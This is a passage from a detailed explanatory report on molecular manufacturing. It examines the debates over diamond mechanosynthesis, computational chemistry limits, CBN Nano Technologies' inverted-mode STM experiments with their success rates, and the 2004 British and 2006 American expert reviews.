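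The first problem was how to hold the tool molecules, which have only a few dozen atoms and are too small for a microscope to grip. Freitas proposed attaching them to a surface with their tips down and growing a diamond crystal around each by vapour deposition, to serve as a handle. The crystal would widen upwards like an inverted pyramid, and an instrument would then break it off with the tool attached. Moriarty doubted that diamond would grow in that shape, and Jones thought it very probably would not.

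Phoenix answered that instead of growing a pyramid, an experimenter could press a broken microscope tip onto the molecule, let whatever bonds formed hold it, and pluck it off the surface. Moriarty pointed out that Freitas himself had called the result an inferior tool, because nobody could control the position, orientation, number or stiffness of the molecules. Moriarty had the better argument, because a method that leaves the tool at an unknown angle can't provide the accuracy that the simulations assume.

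The next problem was working with more than one tool. In a later post on Soft Machines, Jones listed the steps any such machine would repeat: remove the hydrogen from a chosen point, fetch a building block, carry it to the point, bond it there, and cover the new surface with hydrogen if necessary. Removing hydrogen and adding carbon take different tools, so an experimenter with one microscope has to put down the first tool, pick up the second and return to the same few atoms. Reloading is harder still, because the experimenter has to use one tool to locate the tip of another. Moriarty considered even the most basic reaction of this kind "practically near-impossible", and a commenter, Hal Finney, understood him to doubt that anyone could repeat a simple two-reaction cycle several times within five years.

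Phoenix later suggested a microscope with two tips, each able to move and turn in every direction. Moriarty replied that the instrument did not measure and correct the actual positions of its tips, and that the tips were about 10 nanometres in radius. He added that nobody had set it up to work in the necessary vacuum, though he accepted that nothing fundamental prevented this.

Returning the tip to the same place now looks like the most manageable of the difficulties. *Automated position corrections for Atomically Precise STM lithography of Si(001):H* (Alexander, Ballard and colleagues) describes a process that uses a reference mark and the regular rows of atoms on hydrogen-covered silicon to guide a tip back to chosen atoms. But silicon is easier to work with than diamond, and the US Department of Energy has since listed imprecise tips, tip crashes, drift caused by heat and poor repeatability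 among the main challenges in a related project.

Checking the result is difficult because the microscope usually uses the same tip for building and imaging. Moriarty said he had lost count of the experiments that ended when a molecule stuck permanently to the tip. Phoenix correctly replied that an atomic force microscope can form an image without touching the surface. But it resolves single atoms by bringing the tip close enough for bonds to begin to form, which is risky with a tip designed to react.

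Finney defended Drexler on a separate point, a drawing in *Nanosystems* in which two tools approach a single site at right angles. Moriarty had argued that even supports with tips one nanometre in radius would collide. Finney answered that the drawing showed a mature technology, so the shapes of present-day tips were irrelevant. Moriarty replied in Soft Machines that surface physics limits the shape of any tip. Both points are reasonable, so Drexler's supporters need to specify the whole tool, including its support, and calculate whether it fits.

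Phoenix wrote afterwards that he had probably conceded too easily. Jones wrote on Soft Machines that the problems would probably stop Freitas's scheme from working in its original form, but he valued a proposal concrete enough to criticise. The exchange left Moriarty more sceptical of molecular manufacturing, though he still expected a limited number of steps to be possible on hydrogen-covered diamond or silicon. He and Freitas agreed to work together, and Moriarty later attempted mechanosynthesis in his laboratory.

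### The Minimal Toolset

A single dimer tool could not resolve Moriarty's broader complaint that *Nanosystems* lacked the detailed chemistry for building its machines. Freitas, Allis and Merkle (2006) compared further germanium designs in *Horizontal Ge-Substituted Polymantane-Based C2 Dimer Placement Tooltip Motifs for Diamond Mechanosynthesis* and explained that different structures need different tools.

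Freitas and Merkle published a much fuller answer in 2008, *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis*. The paper describes nine tools and 65 reaction sequences, with 328 steps in total. It also examines 354 unwanted side reactions and reports 1,321 DFT energies. The work took three years, according to the Nanofactory Collaboration. The calculations used about 102,000 processor-hours, or nearly twelve years on one processor.

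Three of the tools do most of the building. One removes hydrogen, one adds it and one places carbon dimers. The other six mainly help to make and reload tools. All nine consist only of carbon, hydrogen and germanium, and the raw materials are simple molecules such as methane and acetylene. In theory, the set can make and reload all of its own tools and build flat diamond surfaces, carbon chains, graphene and nanotubes. Freitas and Merkle expected the reactions to be highly reliable at 80 kelvin and moderately reliable at 300 kelvin.

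The Nanofactory Collaboration had asked for a set of tools "necessary and sufficient" to build simple diamond structures. If the calculations are right, nine tools are sufficient, but the paper calls the set "minimal" without proving that eight could not do the job. The paper's list of diamond products also leaves out the curved and strained surfaces of gears and bearings. The Kurzweil Library's *Mechanosynthesis toolset is important new step toward the nanofactory* reports Merkle as saying that the tools could also make ceramics, but most ceramics contain elements for which the set has no tool.

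The paper still considerably weakens Smalley's argument that very few reactions would work reliably, because it lists 65 reaction sequences with energies that other chemists can check.

Moriarty's practical objections apply to this set of tools almost unchanged. The set can make all its own tools only after someone has made the first ones another way, and each sequence requires the operator to bring the right tool to the right atom and know what happened there. The list of side reactions covers only those Freitas and Merkle thought plausible. Allis and colleagues later used distributed computing to generate more ways the tools could go wrong, which suggests that Freitas and Merkle did not consider the list complete.

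A later experiment gives the germanium designs some support. Clarcia, Enright and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Freitas and Merkle, used a germanium-substituted adamantane tool to place carbon dimers, though they did this on silicon and at 4 kelvin.

### Accuracy and cost

DFT predictions of reaction barriers are often wrong by a few tenths of an electronvolt. Because reaction rates depend exponentially on energy, an error of 0.2 electronvolts changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 2,000 at room temperature and about four trillion at 80 kelvin. Cooling makes the easier of two reactions more dominant, so it helps only if the calculation is right about which one is easier. For the germanium tool, the calculated difference of 0.66 electronvolts in favour of taking the dimer back is probably large enough that its sign is correct. The sign is more certain for Allis and Drexler's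 tool, where the difference is 1.6 electronvolts in favour of the transfer.

DFT is least reliable while bonds are partly broken, which is the stage that matters most in mechanosynthesis. Mann and colleagues warned that their method could considerably overestimate the energy barrier that keeps two loaded tools from fusing, and that the tools might therefore fuse at room temperature.

More accurate methods exist, but their computing time rises steeply with the number of atoms. The time for an ordinary DFT calculation increases roughly as the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms makes it 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 times longer. For the version of coupled-cluster theory that chemists trust most, the time increases as the seventh power, so doubling the atoms makes it 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 times longer. Going from 10 atoms to the 250 in Mann's model multiplies the time for DFT by about 16,000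 and for coupled-cluster theory by about six billion.

Researchers therefore use the best method on very small models. In 2006, Berhane Temelso and colleagues used it to model a carbon-based tool removing hydrogen, and found barriers below about 0.13 electronvolts. This is good evidence that the reaction is easy, but they used a two-carbon fragment in place of the tool and isobutane, a four-carbon molecule, in place of the diamond surface. Researchers cannot use such a small model to test whether the tool's support bumps into the workpiece or whether a large surface rearranges.

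Even ordinary DFT is far too slow for a whole machine. If one calculation on 250 atoms takes a day, the same calculation on the 4 million atoms in Drexler's arm would take about eleven billion years on the same computers. Simpler formulas describe the stiff parts of an arm quite well, so nobody needs to run DFT on the whole arm. But researchers must decide in advance where bonds might break, and the simulation will miss reactions anywhere else.

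Machine-learned force fields have made these simulations much faster. A force field is a formula that gives the forces on atoms directly from their positions. Older ones were fast, but most assumed that the bonds never changed. The newer ones are neural networks that researchers train on DFT results, and they allow bonds to break and form. In May 2025, Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released Open Molecules 2025, a training set of more than 100 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. The laboratory estimated that a trained network runs about 10,000 times faster than DFT, and its computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms.

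At that speed, researchers could simulate 50,000 attempts with the germanium tool in the computing time Mann used for five, enough to estimate the success rate to within half a percentage point. They could also lift the tool at a realistic pace. At 10 centimetres per second, it takes three nanoseconds to rise 0.3 nanometres. That is 3,000 times as long as the period covered by one of Mann's simulations, but simulating it would now take less computing time than one of his did. Simulated trials still could not confirm the error rates that Drexler projected. Even if all 50,000 attempts succeeded, researchers could conclude only that failures are probably rarer than one in 17,000, whereas *Nanosystems* relies on a rate of one in 10<sup>15</sup>.

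The networks also reproduce the errors of the DFT calculations they were trained on, and they add their own when atoms are in unfamiliar arrangements. Bowen Deng, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues found in *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) that three widely used networks underestimated energies and forces at surfaces and defects, because their training data came mostly from ordinary crystals with atoms near their resting positions. A small amount of additional DFT data corrected much of the error. A carbon dimer halfway between a germanium tool and bare diamond is an unfamiliar arrangement, so researchers would have to add DFT calculations of that reaction to the training data before trusting a network to simulate it.

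## Laboratory experiments in mechanical atom placement

In 1990, Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer spelled IBM's name by sliding xenon atoms across nickel with a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM). Mechanosynthesis involves much stronger bonds, which the operator has to make or break without using heat, light or electric current to start the reaction. Experimenters took more than a decade to do this with single silicon atoms, and first did it with carbon dimers in 2026.

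### Silicon and tin

Researchers first broke strong bonds at chosen atoms with electricity. They usually work on silicon whose surface atoms each hold one hydrogen atom. An STM tip held over a hydrogen atom can send electrons into its bond until the bond breaks. According to *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025), at high electron energies the amount of hydrogen removed depends only on how many electrons arrive. At lower energies, where the method is more precise, it depends on the rate at which they arrive, apparently because the electrons have to build up vibration in the bond.

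The exposed silicon atom is reactive, and a molecule of phosphine gas will stick to it. Researchers have used this to put single phosphorus atoms into silicon. *Atomic-scale manipulation and in situ characterization with scanning tunneling microscopy* (2019) describes how a tip can also correct mistakes by putting hydrogen back on an atom exposed by accident. The patterns survive at room temperature. But the tip only prepares the site, and the phosphine drifts in and attaches by itself.

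In 2003, the year Drexler and Smalley exchanged their letters, a group at Osaka University removed and replaced single silicon atoms using mechanical force alone, with no applied voltage. *Mechanical Atom Manipulation and Artificial Nanostructuring at Low Temperature* (Oyabu, Custance and colleagues, 2006) describes the method. With the surface at 78 kelvin, the group lowered the tip of an atomic force microscope (AFM) onto a chosen atom until the atom came away. They could also place a single atom in a chosen gap.

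Five years later the same group was working at room temperature. Abe and Sugimoto explain in *"Atomic Pen" Performed with Force Microscopy* that the group discovered the technique by accident, when a tip swapped atoms with the surface during imaging. The surface was a single layer of tin atoms on silicon, with a few silicon atoms scattered among the tin. To repeat the swap on purpose, they positioned the tip over a silicon atom to within 0.01 nanometres and lowered it until its vibration frequency jumped. When they withdrew it, a tin atom from the tip had taken the silicon atom's place. They could put a silicon atom back in the same way.

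A tip that pulls on an atom tends to keep it, which was the basis of Smalley's sticky-fingers objection. In these experiments, according to NIMS's *A new manipulation method based on atomic force microscopy* (2008), the tip pressed so close to the surface that the two repelled each other. Foresight Institute's *Mechanosynthesis with AFM as a step toward advanced nanotechnology* describes a point in the accompanying simulations when the last atom of the tip and the target atom have equal numbers of bonds to their surroundings. Neither atom then belongs to the tip or the surface, so they can trade places. The group wrote the chemical symbol "Si" with twelve silicon atoms, about ten times faster than by pushing atoms sideways.

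This was good evidence that, at room temperature, a tip can release a strongly bonded atom where the operator wants it. Each swap replaces one atom with another, though, so the method can draw a pattern within a layer but cannot build on top of it.

### Moriarty's attempt on diamond

Despite his doubts about dimer tools, Philip Moriarty tried to work on diamond in a project that started in 2008. He later told titotal that ten months of work produced "no more than a few, poorly resolved" AFM images. His group then moved to silicon and used a tip to operate a mechanical switch on the surface. The group never tested a dimer tool on diamond.

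Moriarty gave two practical reasons. First, a tip often goes blunt. On silicon, the experimenter can restore it by pushing it gently into the surface, where it picks up silicon atoms. Diamond is too hard for this, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Second, good diamond surfaces take a lot of work to prepare, whereas passing a current through silicon heats it to about 1,200 degrees Celsius and leaves large flat terraces. The published simulations of dimer tools could not have revealed either problem, because they began with a perfect tool above a perfect surface.

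In 2023, titotal concluded that the calculations were useless for building a nanofactory until imaging improved. Imaging improved in 2024, when *Atomic observation on diamond (001) surfaces with non-contact atomic force microscopy* (Zhang, Yasui et al.) reported the first images of individual carbon atoms on bare diamond, taken at room temperature. Earlier groups had resolved atoms on hydrogen-covered diamond, but bare diamond is harder to image because it conducts poorly and its atoms lie very close together.

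Zhang and colleagues drove off the hydrogen by heating the crystal to about 1,290 kelvin and scanned it with a reactive silicon tip. The surface pulled on the tip with up to 2.7 billionths of a newton, nine times the pull of hydrogen-covered diamond. Their DFT calculations gave 3.35 billionths, about a quarter too high but close enough to attribute the force to a silicon–carbon bond that forms as the tip comes over each atom and breaks as it moves away. The microscope therefore images diamond by repeatedly making and breaking bonds, though the tip leaves nothing behind. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the same force to move atoms.

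Individual atoms on a diamond surface are still harder to alter than to image. In *Identification of defects and the origins of surface noise*, Sung, Oberg and colleagues (2024) applied three-second voltage sweeps with an STM over hydrogen-covered diamond, which sometimes removed a hydrogen atom from a surface defect and sometimes added one. Removal rarely worked, was difficult to repeat, and affected defects up to a nanometre from the tip. Between 0.5 and 2 per cent of the surface carbon atoms also had reactive defects, most of them places where hydrogen was missing. A patch of a hundred atoms would contain about one such defect on average, which a builder would have to find and repair or avoid.

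### How inverted-mode STM works

CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company funded by the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government, chose silicon as its building surface. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's method. Freitas, Merkle and Damian Allis, who had spent years simulating diamond tools, are among the paper's co-authors.

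In an ordinary STM, a sharp tip scans a flat sample, and the experimenter rarely knows how the last few atoms of the tip are arranged. Moriarty had objected that nobody could fix a tool molecule to such a tip at a known angle. CBN avoids this problem by putting the tool molecules on the flat sample and building on the probe above them. The procedure has six steps.

1. **Make a flat probe.** Technicians etch a pyramid about a fifth of a millimetre tall on a silicon chip and heat it to 1,200 degrees Celsius for five minutes. The point becomes a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across, and they can renew it at least a dozen times.
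2. **Scatter the tools.** Tool molecules settle thinly on the sample from a vapour. Each has an adamantane cage containing one germanium atom, with three legs that bond to silicon. At the top are two carbon atoms with an iodine atom as a protective cap.
3. **Find an upright molecule.** As the probe scans, each molecule that stands upright acts as a tiny tip and produces an image of the terrace above it. Molecules that have landed badly give poor images or none.
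4. **Remove the cap.** Away from the building site, the operator raises the voltage until the iodine comes off, which leaves the end carbon atom highly reactive. The height and appearance of the image change at the same moment.
5. **Bring the parts together.** The operator lines up the molecule with the target, sets the voltage to zero, and moves the probe towards the molecule and back. After each attempt the operator takes another image, and if nothing has changed, goes 0.05 nanometres deeper.
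6. **Inspect the result.** The operator moves to a fresh molecule and uses it to image the same site. That molecule can then serve as the tool for the next step.

This approach answers much of Moriarty's practical criticism. Changing tools takes only a sideways movement, each tool is used once and so never needs reloading, and the operator can use one molecule to do the work and another to check it. The structure of the atoms at the end of the tool is also known, because chemists made the whole molecule in a flask.

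The method still depends on much trial and error. Before they settled on heated chips, Barrera and colleagues tried to form a flat silicon probe inside the microscope by pressing it against the sample and pulling it away. Making one good probe took them from a few hours to a month. They don't know why only some molecules give good images of a hydrogen-covered probe, or what happens to the molecules that "break" during use.

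CBN can also change which atoms the molecule carries. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a blog post by a CBN researcher, describes a smaller molecule that stands on three legs and, when activated, makes available a single carbon atom with two hydrogen atoms attached.

### Removing hydrogen

Moriarty complained in 2005 that nobody had mechanically removed a single hydrogen atom. Barrera and colleagues tried this reaction first, and did it on silicon at about 4 kelvin. According to their calculations, the hydrogen atom's energy is about 2 electronvolts lower on the tool's carbon atom than on the silicon. When the tool is 0.1 nanometres too far away, there is an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts between the two positions. The thermal energy *kT* is only about 0.0003 electronvolts at 4 kelvin, so the atom has no realistic chance of crossing the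 barrier through heat. As the tool approaches, the barrier disappears and the atom moves to the tool.

It worked in 27 of 28 trials. In the one failure, the tool broke, the probe went too deep, and a large area lost its hydrogen. But the aim was worse than the chemistry. Only 20 of the 27 hydrogen atoms came from the chosen site, and the other seven came from somewhere else nearby. When Barrera and colleagues went on to remove a second atom to make a pair of exposed sites, they succeeded in all 24 trials and hit the target in 21. The chance of getting both atoms right was therefore

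20/28 × 21/24 ≈ 0.63

An operator can sometimes correct a near miss, because scanning can make the exposed site hop between the two silicon atoms of a surface pair.

### Placing carbon and removing silicon

Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, brought the same tool up to bare silicon, where it can leave its carbon dimer behind. The end of the dimer bonds to a silicon atom. As the tool withdraws, it pulls on a chain of bonds, and one of them has to give:

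- If the bond between germanium and carbon breaks, the dimer stays on the silicon surface.
- If the new bond between carbon and silicon breaks, the tool takes its dimer back and nothing has changed.
- If the silicon atom's bonds to the crystal break, the tool pulls that atom out of the surface.

The dimer stayed in 107 of 197 trials, or 54 per cent. When it stayed, it could settle in any of three positions, one of them rare. Blue and colleagues found that they could aim for a particular structure only if it took about five steps or fewer. At 54 per cent a step, five donations in a row would succeed about once in 21 attempts, and less often if dimers in the wrong position counted as failures.

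Blue and colleagues then redesigned the tool for removing silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which raised the calculated strength of the tool's bond to the dimer from 5.21 to 5.49 electronvolts, and shortened the legs so that the molecule could sit on the surface in fewer ways. The new tool removed a silicon atom in 63 of 63 trials at 4 kelvin and 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin, and never left a dimer behind. They had expected the change to favour removal, so simple bond energies were a useful guide to design here.

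They used this tool to cut an L shape out of the surface by removing about ten atoms. In some cases a second silicon atom came loose and stayed on the surface, but they could pick it up with another tool, a small example of error correction.

### Carbon on prepared silicon

The best results for adding carbon came from preparing the surface. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the original germanium tool on silicon covered with hydrogen. They first removed two hydrogen atoms, one on each side of a trough between two rows of silicon atoms, so that the carbon dimer could bond easily only to the two exposed silicon atoms. The success rate, this time counting only the intended structure in the intended place, rose from 54 per cent to 93 per cent.

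Cowie and colleagues simulated what probably happens. The dimer attaches to one exposed silicon atom and briefly stands upright when the tool pulls away. It then tips over the trough and bonds to the other exposed atom. The pull of the retreating tool supplies the energy to break its bond to germanium.

In the laboratory, the bond to germanium nearly always broke first, which simple bond energies would not have predicted. In calculations on small model molecules, the bond the tool had to break was slightly stronger than the one it had to leave intact, at 5.20 against 5.14 electronvolts. DFT errors are often larger than that difference, so the calculations could not settle which bond would break. The fuller simulation, which followed the tool's approach and withdrawal, agrees with the laboratory result. It also supports the idea that how the tool pulls can matter more than which final arrangement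 has the lower energy.

Cowie and colleagues repeated the operation with fresh tools to place nine dimers, or 18 carbon atoms, in the shape of an X. They also placed second dimers on top of earlier ones. Each pair bonded to form a four-carbon chain that bridges the trough, a structure nobody had reported on silicon before. The single dimers lasted for days to weeks at 4 kelvin, and the chains for days or longer.

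Only the bonding step was purely mechanical. Cowie and colleagues used voltage to remove the iodine from each tool and the hydrogen covering the silicon atoms. They could have removed the hydrogen mechanically, but in Barrera's trials that method missed the chosen atom fairly often.

The microscope does not identify elements directly, so Cowie and colleagues had to infer what they had made. Their images closely matched simulated images of the proposed structures, and the image of the tool changed as expected when the tool lost its dimer. For the four-carbon chain, the simulated image had a dark line that the experimental image lacked, which they attribute to limited resolution. The evidence is strong, though it all comes from one company, which has filed patents on the work and does not publish the underlying data.

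### What the yields allow

Cowie and colleagues measured the success rate of each step in making two four-carbon chains side by side. Multiplying these rates gives the chance of completing the whole sequence without a mistake.

| Step | Successes | Rate (95% interval) | Chance of success up to here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one dimer | 184 of 197 | 93% (89–96%) | 93% |
| Place a second beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% (91–99%) | 91% |
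| Extend one dimer into a chain | 45 of 49 | 92% (81–97%) | 83% |
| Extend the other | 27 of 32 | 84% (68–93%) | 70% |

The last step is the hardest, perhaps because the new dimer can react with the neighbouring chain. It is also the least certain, and its uncertainty alone would put the final figure between 57 and 78 per cent.

A success rate of 93 per cent is remarkable for a reaction between two chosen molecules, but it is far too low for building anything large. At that rate, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is

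0.93<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.0007

or about one attempt in 1,400. An object that takes a million steps would have even odds of being perfect only if the error rate were

ln(2) ÷ 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 7 × 10<sup>−7</sup>

which is one error in about 1.4 million steps. The present rate is about 100,000 times too high. A million steps is not many by the standards of *Nanosystems*, since they would place two million carbon atoms, about half as many atoms as Drexler's robot arm contains.

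The perfect scores for silicon removal do not show that this tool is any closer to the target, because a hundred successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4 per cent. An experimenter would need more than four million successes without a failure to show by trials alone that a reaction fails less than seven times in ten million.

Repair could make such low error rates unnecessary. If the operator could notice and undo every failure, a million steps with a 93 per cent success rate would take about 1.08 million attempts. About 75,000 of those attempts would fail, so an even chance of a perfect object would require that no more than about one failure in 100,000 be permanent.

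Some of the known failures look repairable. In nine of Cowie's 351 trials, the tool took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site instead of depositing its carbon dimer, and other researchers already know how to put hydrogen back on silicon. A misplaced dimer is harder to fix, because the operator would need a tool that removes the carbon without pulling out the silicon.

Building in parts would also help. Suppose the million-step object consisted of 10,000 parts of 100 steps each, and the builder could inspect every part and discard the bad ones. If each step worked 99.9 per cent of the time, about nine parts in ten would be good. The joining steps would still need an error rate below about seven in 100,000, but that is a hundred times the original limit. The builder would also have to release each finished part and attach it to another, and CBN's structures are all still bonded to the silicon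 they stand on.

### Smalley's claims and the missing steps

These experiments refute Smalley's fat-fingers and sticky-fingers arguments as general claims about mechanical chemistry. One tool formed strong bonds at a chosen site without a separate manipulator for every nearby atom, and it released its cargo more than nine times in ten. Smalley's later claim that pushing reactants together would usually cause the wrong reaction is false for these reactions. The tools also worked in a vacuum, so precise chemistry of this kind does not need water or enzymes.

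His claim that the list of reliable reactions would be very short is still unsettled. CBN's list has four main entries: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, attaching a dimer to silicon and attaching a dimer to another dimer. Freitas and Merkle's *Minimal Toolset* calls for 65 reaction sequences, most of which nobody has tried.

The experiments are also a long way from a nanofactory in several other respects.

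**Diamond.** Nobody has yet used a tool to place carbon at chosen sites on diamond. The four-carbon chains are encouraging because the tool had to form a carbon–carbon bond and then let go. But a chain is much simpler than diamond's three-dimensional network, and the problems Moriarty had with tips and surfaces are only partly solved.

**Room temperature.** CBN placed all its carbon at about 4 kelvin. A tool at 300 kelvin would move nearly nine times as far by the classical formula for thermal motion, though the real ratio is somewhat smaller because quantum mechanics keeps atoms moving even near absolute zero. Cowie and colleagues already suspect that sideways bending of the tool causes some of their failures. However, the Osaka group swapped tin and silicon atoms at room temperature, so not every mechanical reaction requires cold.

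Placing atoms this way is slow because the operator takes a new image after every small movement. If one placement took ten minutes, a million would take nineteen years, while a machine of the kind Drexler proposed would take one second. An automatic system that had learned how far to lower the tip could skip most of the images, but without them it could not detect errors.

CBN has not built a large three-dimensional structure. The tallest thing it has built is a chain of four carbon atoms lying over a trough. It has also removed silicon, but this left a pit rather than a solid part. A gear or a bearing would need many layers, and the tool's surroundings would change with each new layer.

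The operator works with one probe and one molecule at a time. Barrera and colleagues etched an array of small silicon probes about four thousandths of a millimetre apart, so making many probes is feasible. Using them together would be harder. If an array a millimetre wide were tilted by a hundredth of a degree, one side would be about 175 nanometres higher than the other, while the reactions depend on movements of 0.05 nanometres. Each probe would probably need its own height control.

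The germanium tool has 49 atoms, including its iodine cap, and chemists make it by ordinary synthesis. It is larger and more complicated than anything it has built. Each tool molecule delivers one dimer, and then the operator has to switch to another. A nanofactory would have to reload its tools and eventually make new ones, as the *Minimal Toolset* calculations propose.

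## Expert reviews and the record of predictions

A British panel assessed molecular manufacturing in 2004, an American panel in 2006, and Open Philanthropy in 2015. None had experiments like CBN's to draw on, so they relied on published calculations, a few simpler experiments and specialists' opinions. Many of those specialists also had a stake in how politicians and the public understood the word "nanotechnology".

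### The fight over a word

In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed a law expanding the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme. By 2006 the programme cost about $1.1 billion a year, according to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006).

Some politicians who supported the law expected it to lead to more than better coatings. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, quoted Representative Michael Burgess on the move "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication." But the journal pointed out in 2005 that nearly all the money went to more ordinary research on small structures.

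Kaplan and Radin describe the definition of nanotechnology as a political matter, because whoever decided what the word meant and whose research counted also influenced funding, legislation and public support. Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, argued that nanotechnology was less a new scientific field than a product of science policy. If so, researchers who worked on particles and coatings had good reason for their mixed feelings about assemblers. Drexler's promises had helped attract money to their field, but his machines frightened people.

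Public fear of grey goo worried scientists. Anthony Seaton, a medical scientist on the British panel, recalled in the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009) that Prince Charles had lent his authority to the worries, that campaigners wanted a moratorium, and that a fight like the one over genetically modified crops seemed to be starting.

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review in his open letter of April 2003, and for a while Congress seemed likely to order one. An earlier version of the nanotechnology bill called for a study of the technical merits of molecular manufacturing, with a timeline and a research agenda if possible. The final version called only for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible, though chemists had already shown that it was. According to The New Atlantis, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group,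 told a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed. The group's president called the ideas of Drexler and his supporters "comic relief".

These interests help explain why Drexler struggled to get a hearing, but they have no bearing on whether an assembler would work. Several of his supporters also had an interest in the outcome, because they were seeking research money.

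### The British review

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published their joint report in July 2004. The engineer Ann Dowling chaired the working group, whose members Seaton described as mostly scientists. The group included Mark Welland, a Cambridge specialist in nanoscale science, and the social psychologist Nick Pidgeon. It was mainly interested in nanoparticles and their possible health effects.

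The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported that many participants at a workshop thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. This summary appeared three weeks before *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the letters between Drexler and Smalley. The final report offered little evidence on assemblers. It discussed them on only two pages, which cite those letters, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, an annotated copy of Open Philanthropy's review, quotes the two pages at length.

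The working group's case against a self-replicating assembler began with Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections, which were already weak as general objections in 2004. The group added that collisions with the surrounding gas or liquid would keep the machine from positioning molecules accurately, which applies to a robot in the open but not to a factory with a vacuum inside. It also cited Whitesides's doubt that the machine could manage the energy its reactions absorb and release. That doubt is fair for any version of the machine, but the group did not compare it with Drexler's published estimates of heat and cooling.

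The group also wrote that the field had made no practical experimental progress, missing the Osaka group's 2003 work with single silicon atoms. It attributed the lack of funded research to the scientific objections, although the field's poor reputation could also have caused it.

The group's verdict was more careful than its reputation suggests. The group reported that most scientists believed the self-replicating nanorobot to be impossible, but itself concluded, correctly, that such a machine was "well beyond the current state of knowledge". It also wrote that Drexler had retracted his position on grey goo, but he had argued that manufacturing did not need free-roaming replicators. He later told Open Philanthropy that such replicators were possible in principle, though only if someone designed them deliberately.

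Seaton remembered that the group's physicists could deal with grey goo "from first principles", but the passage on assemblers contains no calculation. The passage is good evidence of what many scientists thought about nanorobots in 2004, but it offers very little evidence about nanofactories.

### How far the American panel went

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on behalf of the national academies, appointed 23 people to carry out the study Congress had ordered. James Williams, a materials scientist, chaired the committee, and the physicist Cherry Murray was vice-chair. The other members included an economist, a technology lawyer, a member of a community church in California, and Thomas Theis, who directed physical sciences at an IBM laboratory.

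The committee held a three-day workshop in February 2005, and Drexler's side was well represented. The National Research Council lists Drexler as the overview speaker, and Merkle, Phoenix and several other supporters among the other speakers. Don Eigler, who had moved the xenon atoms at IBM, and Nadrian Seeman, who worked on DNA machines, also spoke, but Smalley, Jones and Moriarty did not. The committee was not entirely independent of the British review, because Welland was its consultant and Whitesides helped review its draft.

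Congress had asked only about self-assembly, but the National Research Council committee chose to consider molecular manufacturing as well. Its chapter on feasibility, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), begins with self-assembly, which manufacturers already use to make materials and simple devices. The method fails for complicated products because it cannot correct errors, and the chance of an error grows with the number of parts.

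The committee's remedies were to restrict how the parts can move and to remove bad components between stages. Drexler's factory is supposed to do both, so this part of the argument helps his case by giving a reason to want positional assembly, but it doesn't show that positional assembly would work.

When the committee turned to Drexler's proposals, it wrote that a practical factory would need very few errors, very high speed and nearly perfect thermodynamic efficiency. The demand for efficiency seems too strict. Suppose a factory wasted 5 electronvolts for every carbon atom it placed, more than the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. A kilogram of product would then waste

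5 × 10<sup>25</sup> atoms × 5 eV × 1.6 × 10<sup>−19</sup> J/eV = 4 × 10<sup>7</sup> J

or about 11 kilowatt-hours, somewhat less than smelters use to make a kilogram of aluminium. The factory might have to run slowly to stay cool, but the electricity would not make its products unaffordable.

The committee neither called molecular manufacturing impossible nor endorsed Drexler's calculations. It acknowledged that he had used accepted scientific knowledge, and Open Philanthropy noted that the committee identified no specific technical flaw in his calculations. But the committee wrote that the range of reactions such systems could carry out, their error rates, their speed and their efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It said the same about the best route for research. It wrote that the quality and complexity of the products could "be calculated in theory" but not predicted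 with confidence.

The committee found the ideas hard to evaluate because many of the key steps had not been demonstrated. It compared Drexler's work to Tsiolkovsky's early calculations on spaceflight and to modern studies of space elevators, which would carry cargo into orbit along a cable. People have built rockets that reach space, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the two comparisons illustrate the committee's uncertainty.

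The two panels also gave different accounts of scientific opinion. The British panel wrote that most scientists thought self-replicating nanorobots were impossible, while the American panel wrote that most scientists and engineers in the field thought it was too early to predict what molecular manufacturing systems could eventually do. Both accounts could be true because they concern different machines, but neither panel cited a survey.

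The National Academies committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the abstract models, a recommendation both sides could find something to like in. Foresight Institute's summary, *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, emphasised the experiments. The condition that researchers be able to produce such demonstrations was just as important, because the committee thought the theoretical arguments did not yet amount to a research plan.

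The Nanofactory Collaboration links the recommendation to a 2007 call for proposals from DARPA, the US military's research agency, on building with scanning probes. The agency wanted nanowires, nanotubes and quantum dots, none of which is close to a nanofactory. A British research council funded Moriarty's attempt on diamond with about $3 million over five years, although the British panel had been the more dismissive of the two.

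Drexler got part of the review he had asked for. A serious committee heard him and his colleagues at length but gave the subject only a few pages and did not work through his calculations. In 2004, The New Atlantis had hoped that a feasibility study would settle the matter "once and for all." A longer study might have found mistakes or cleared up misunderstandings, but it could not have supplied the missing experiments.

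### The roadmap and the philanthropic review

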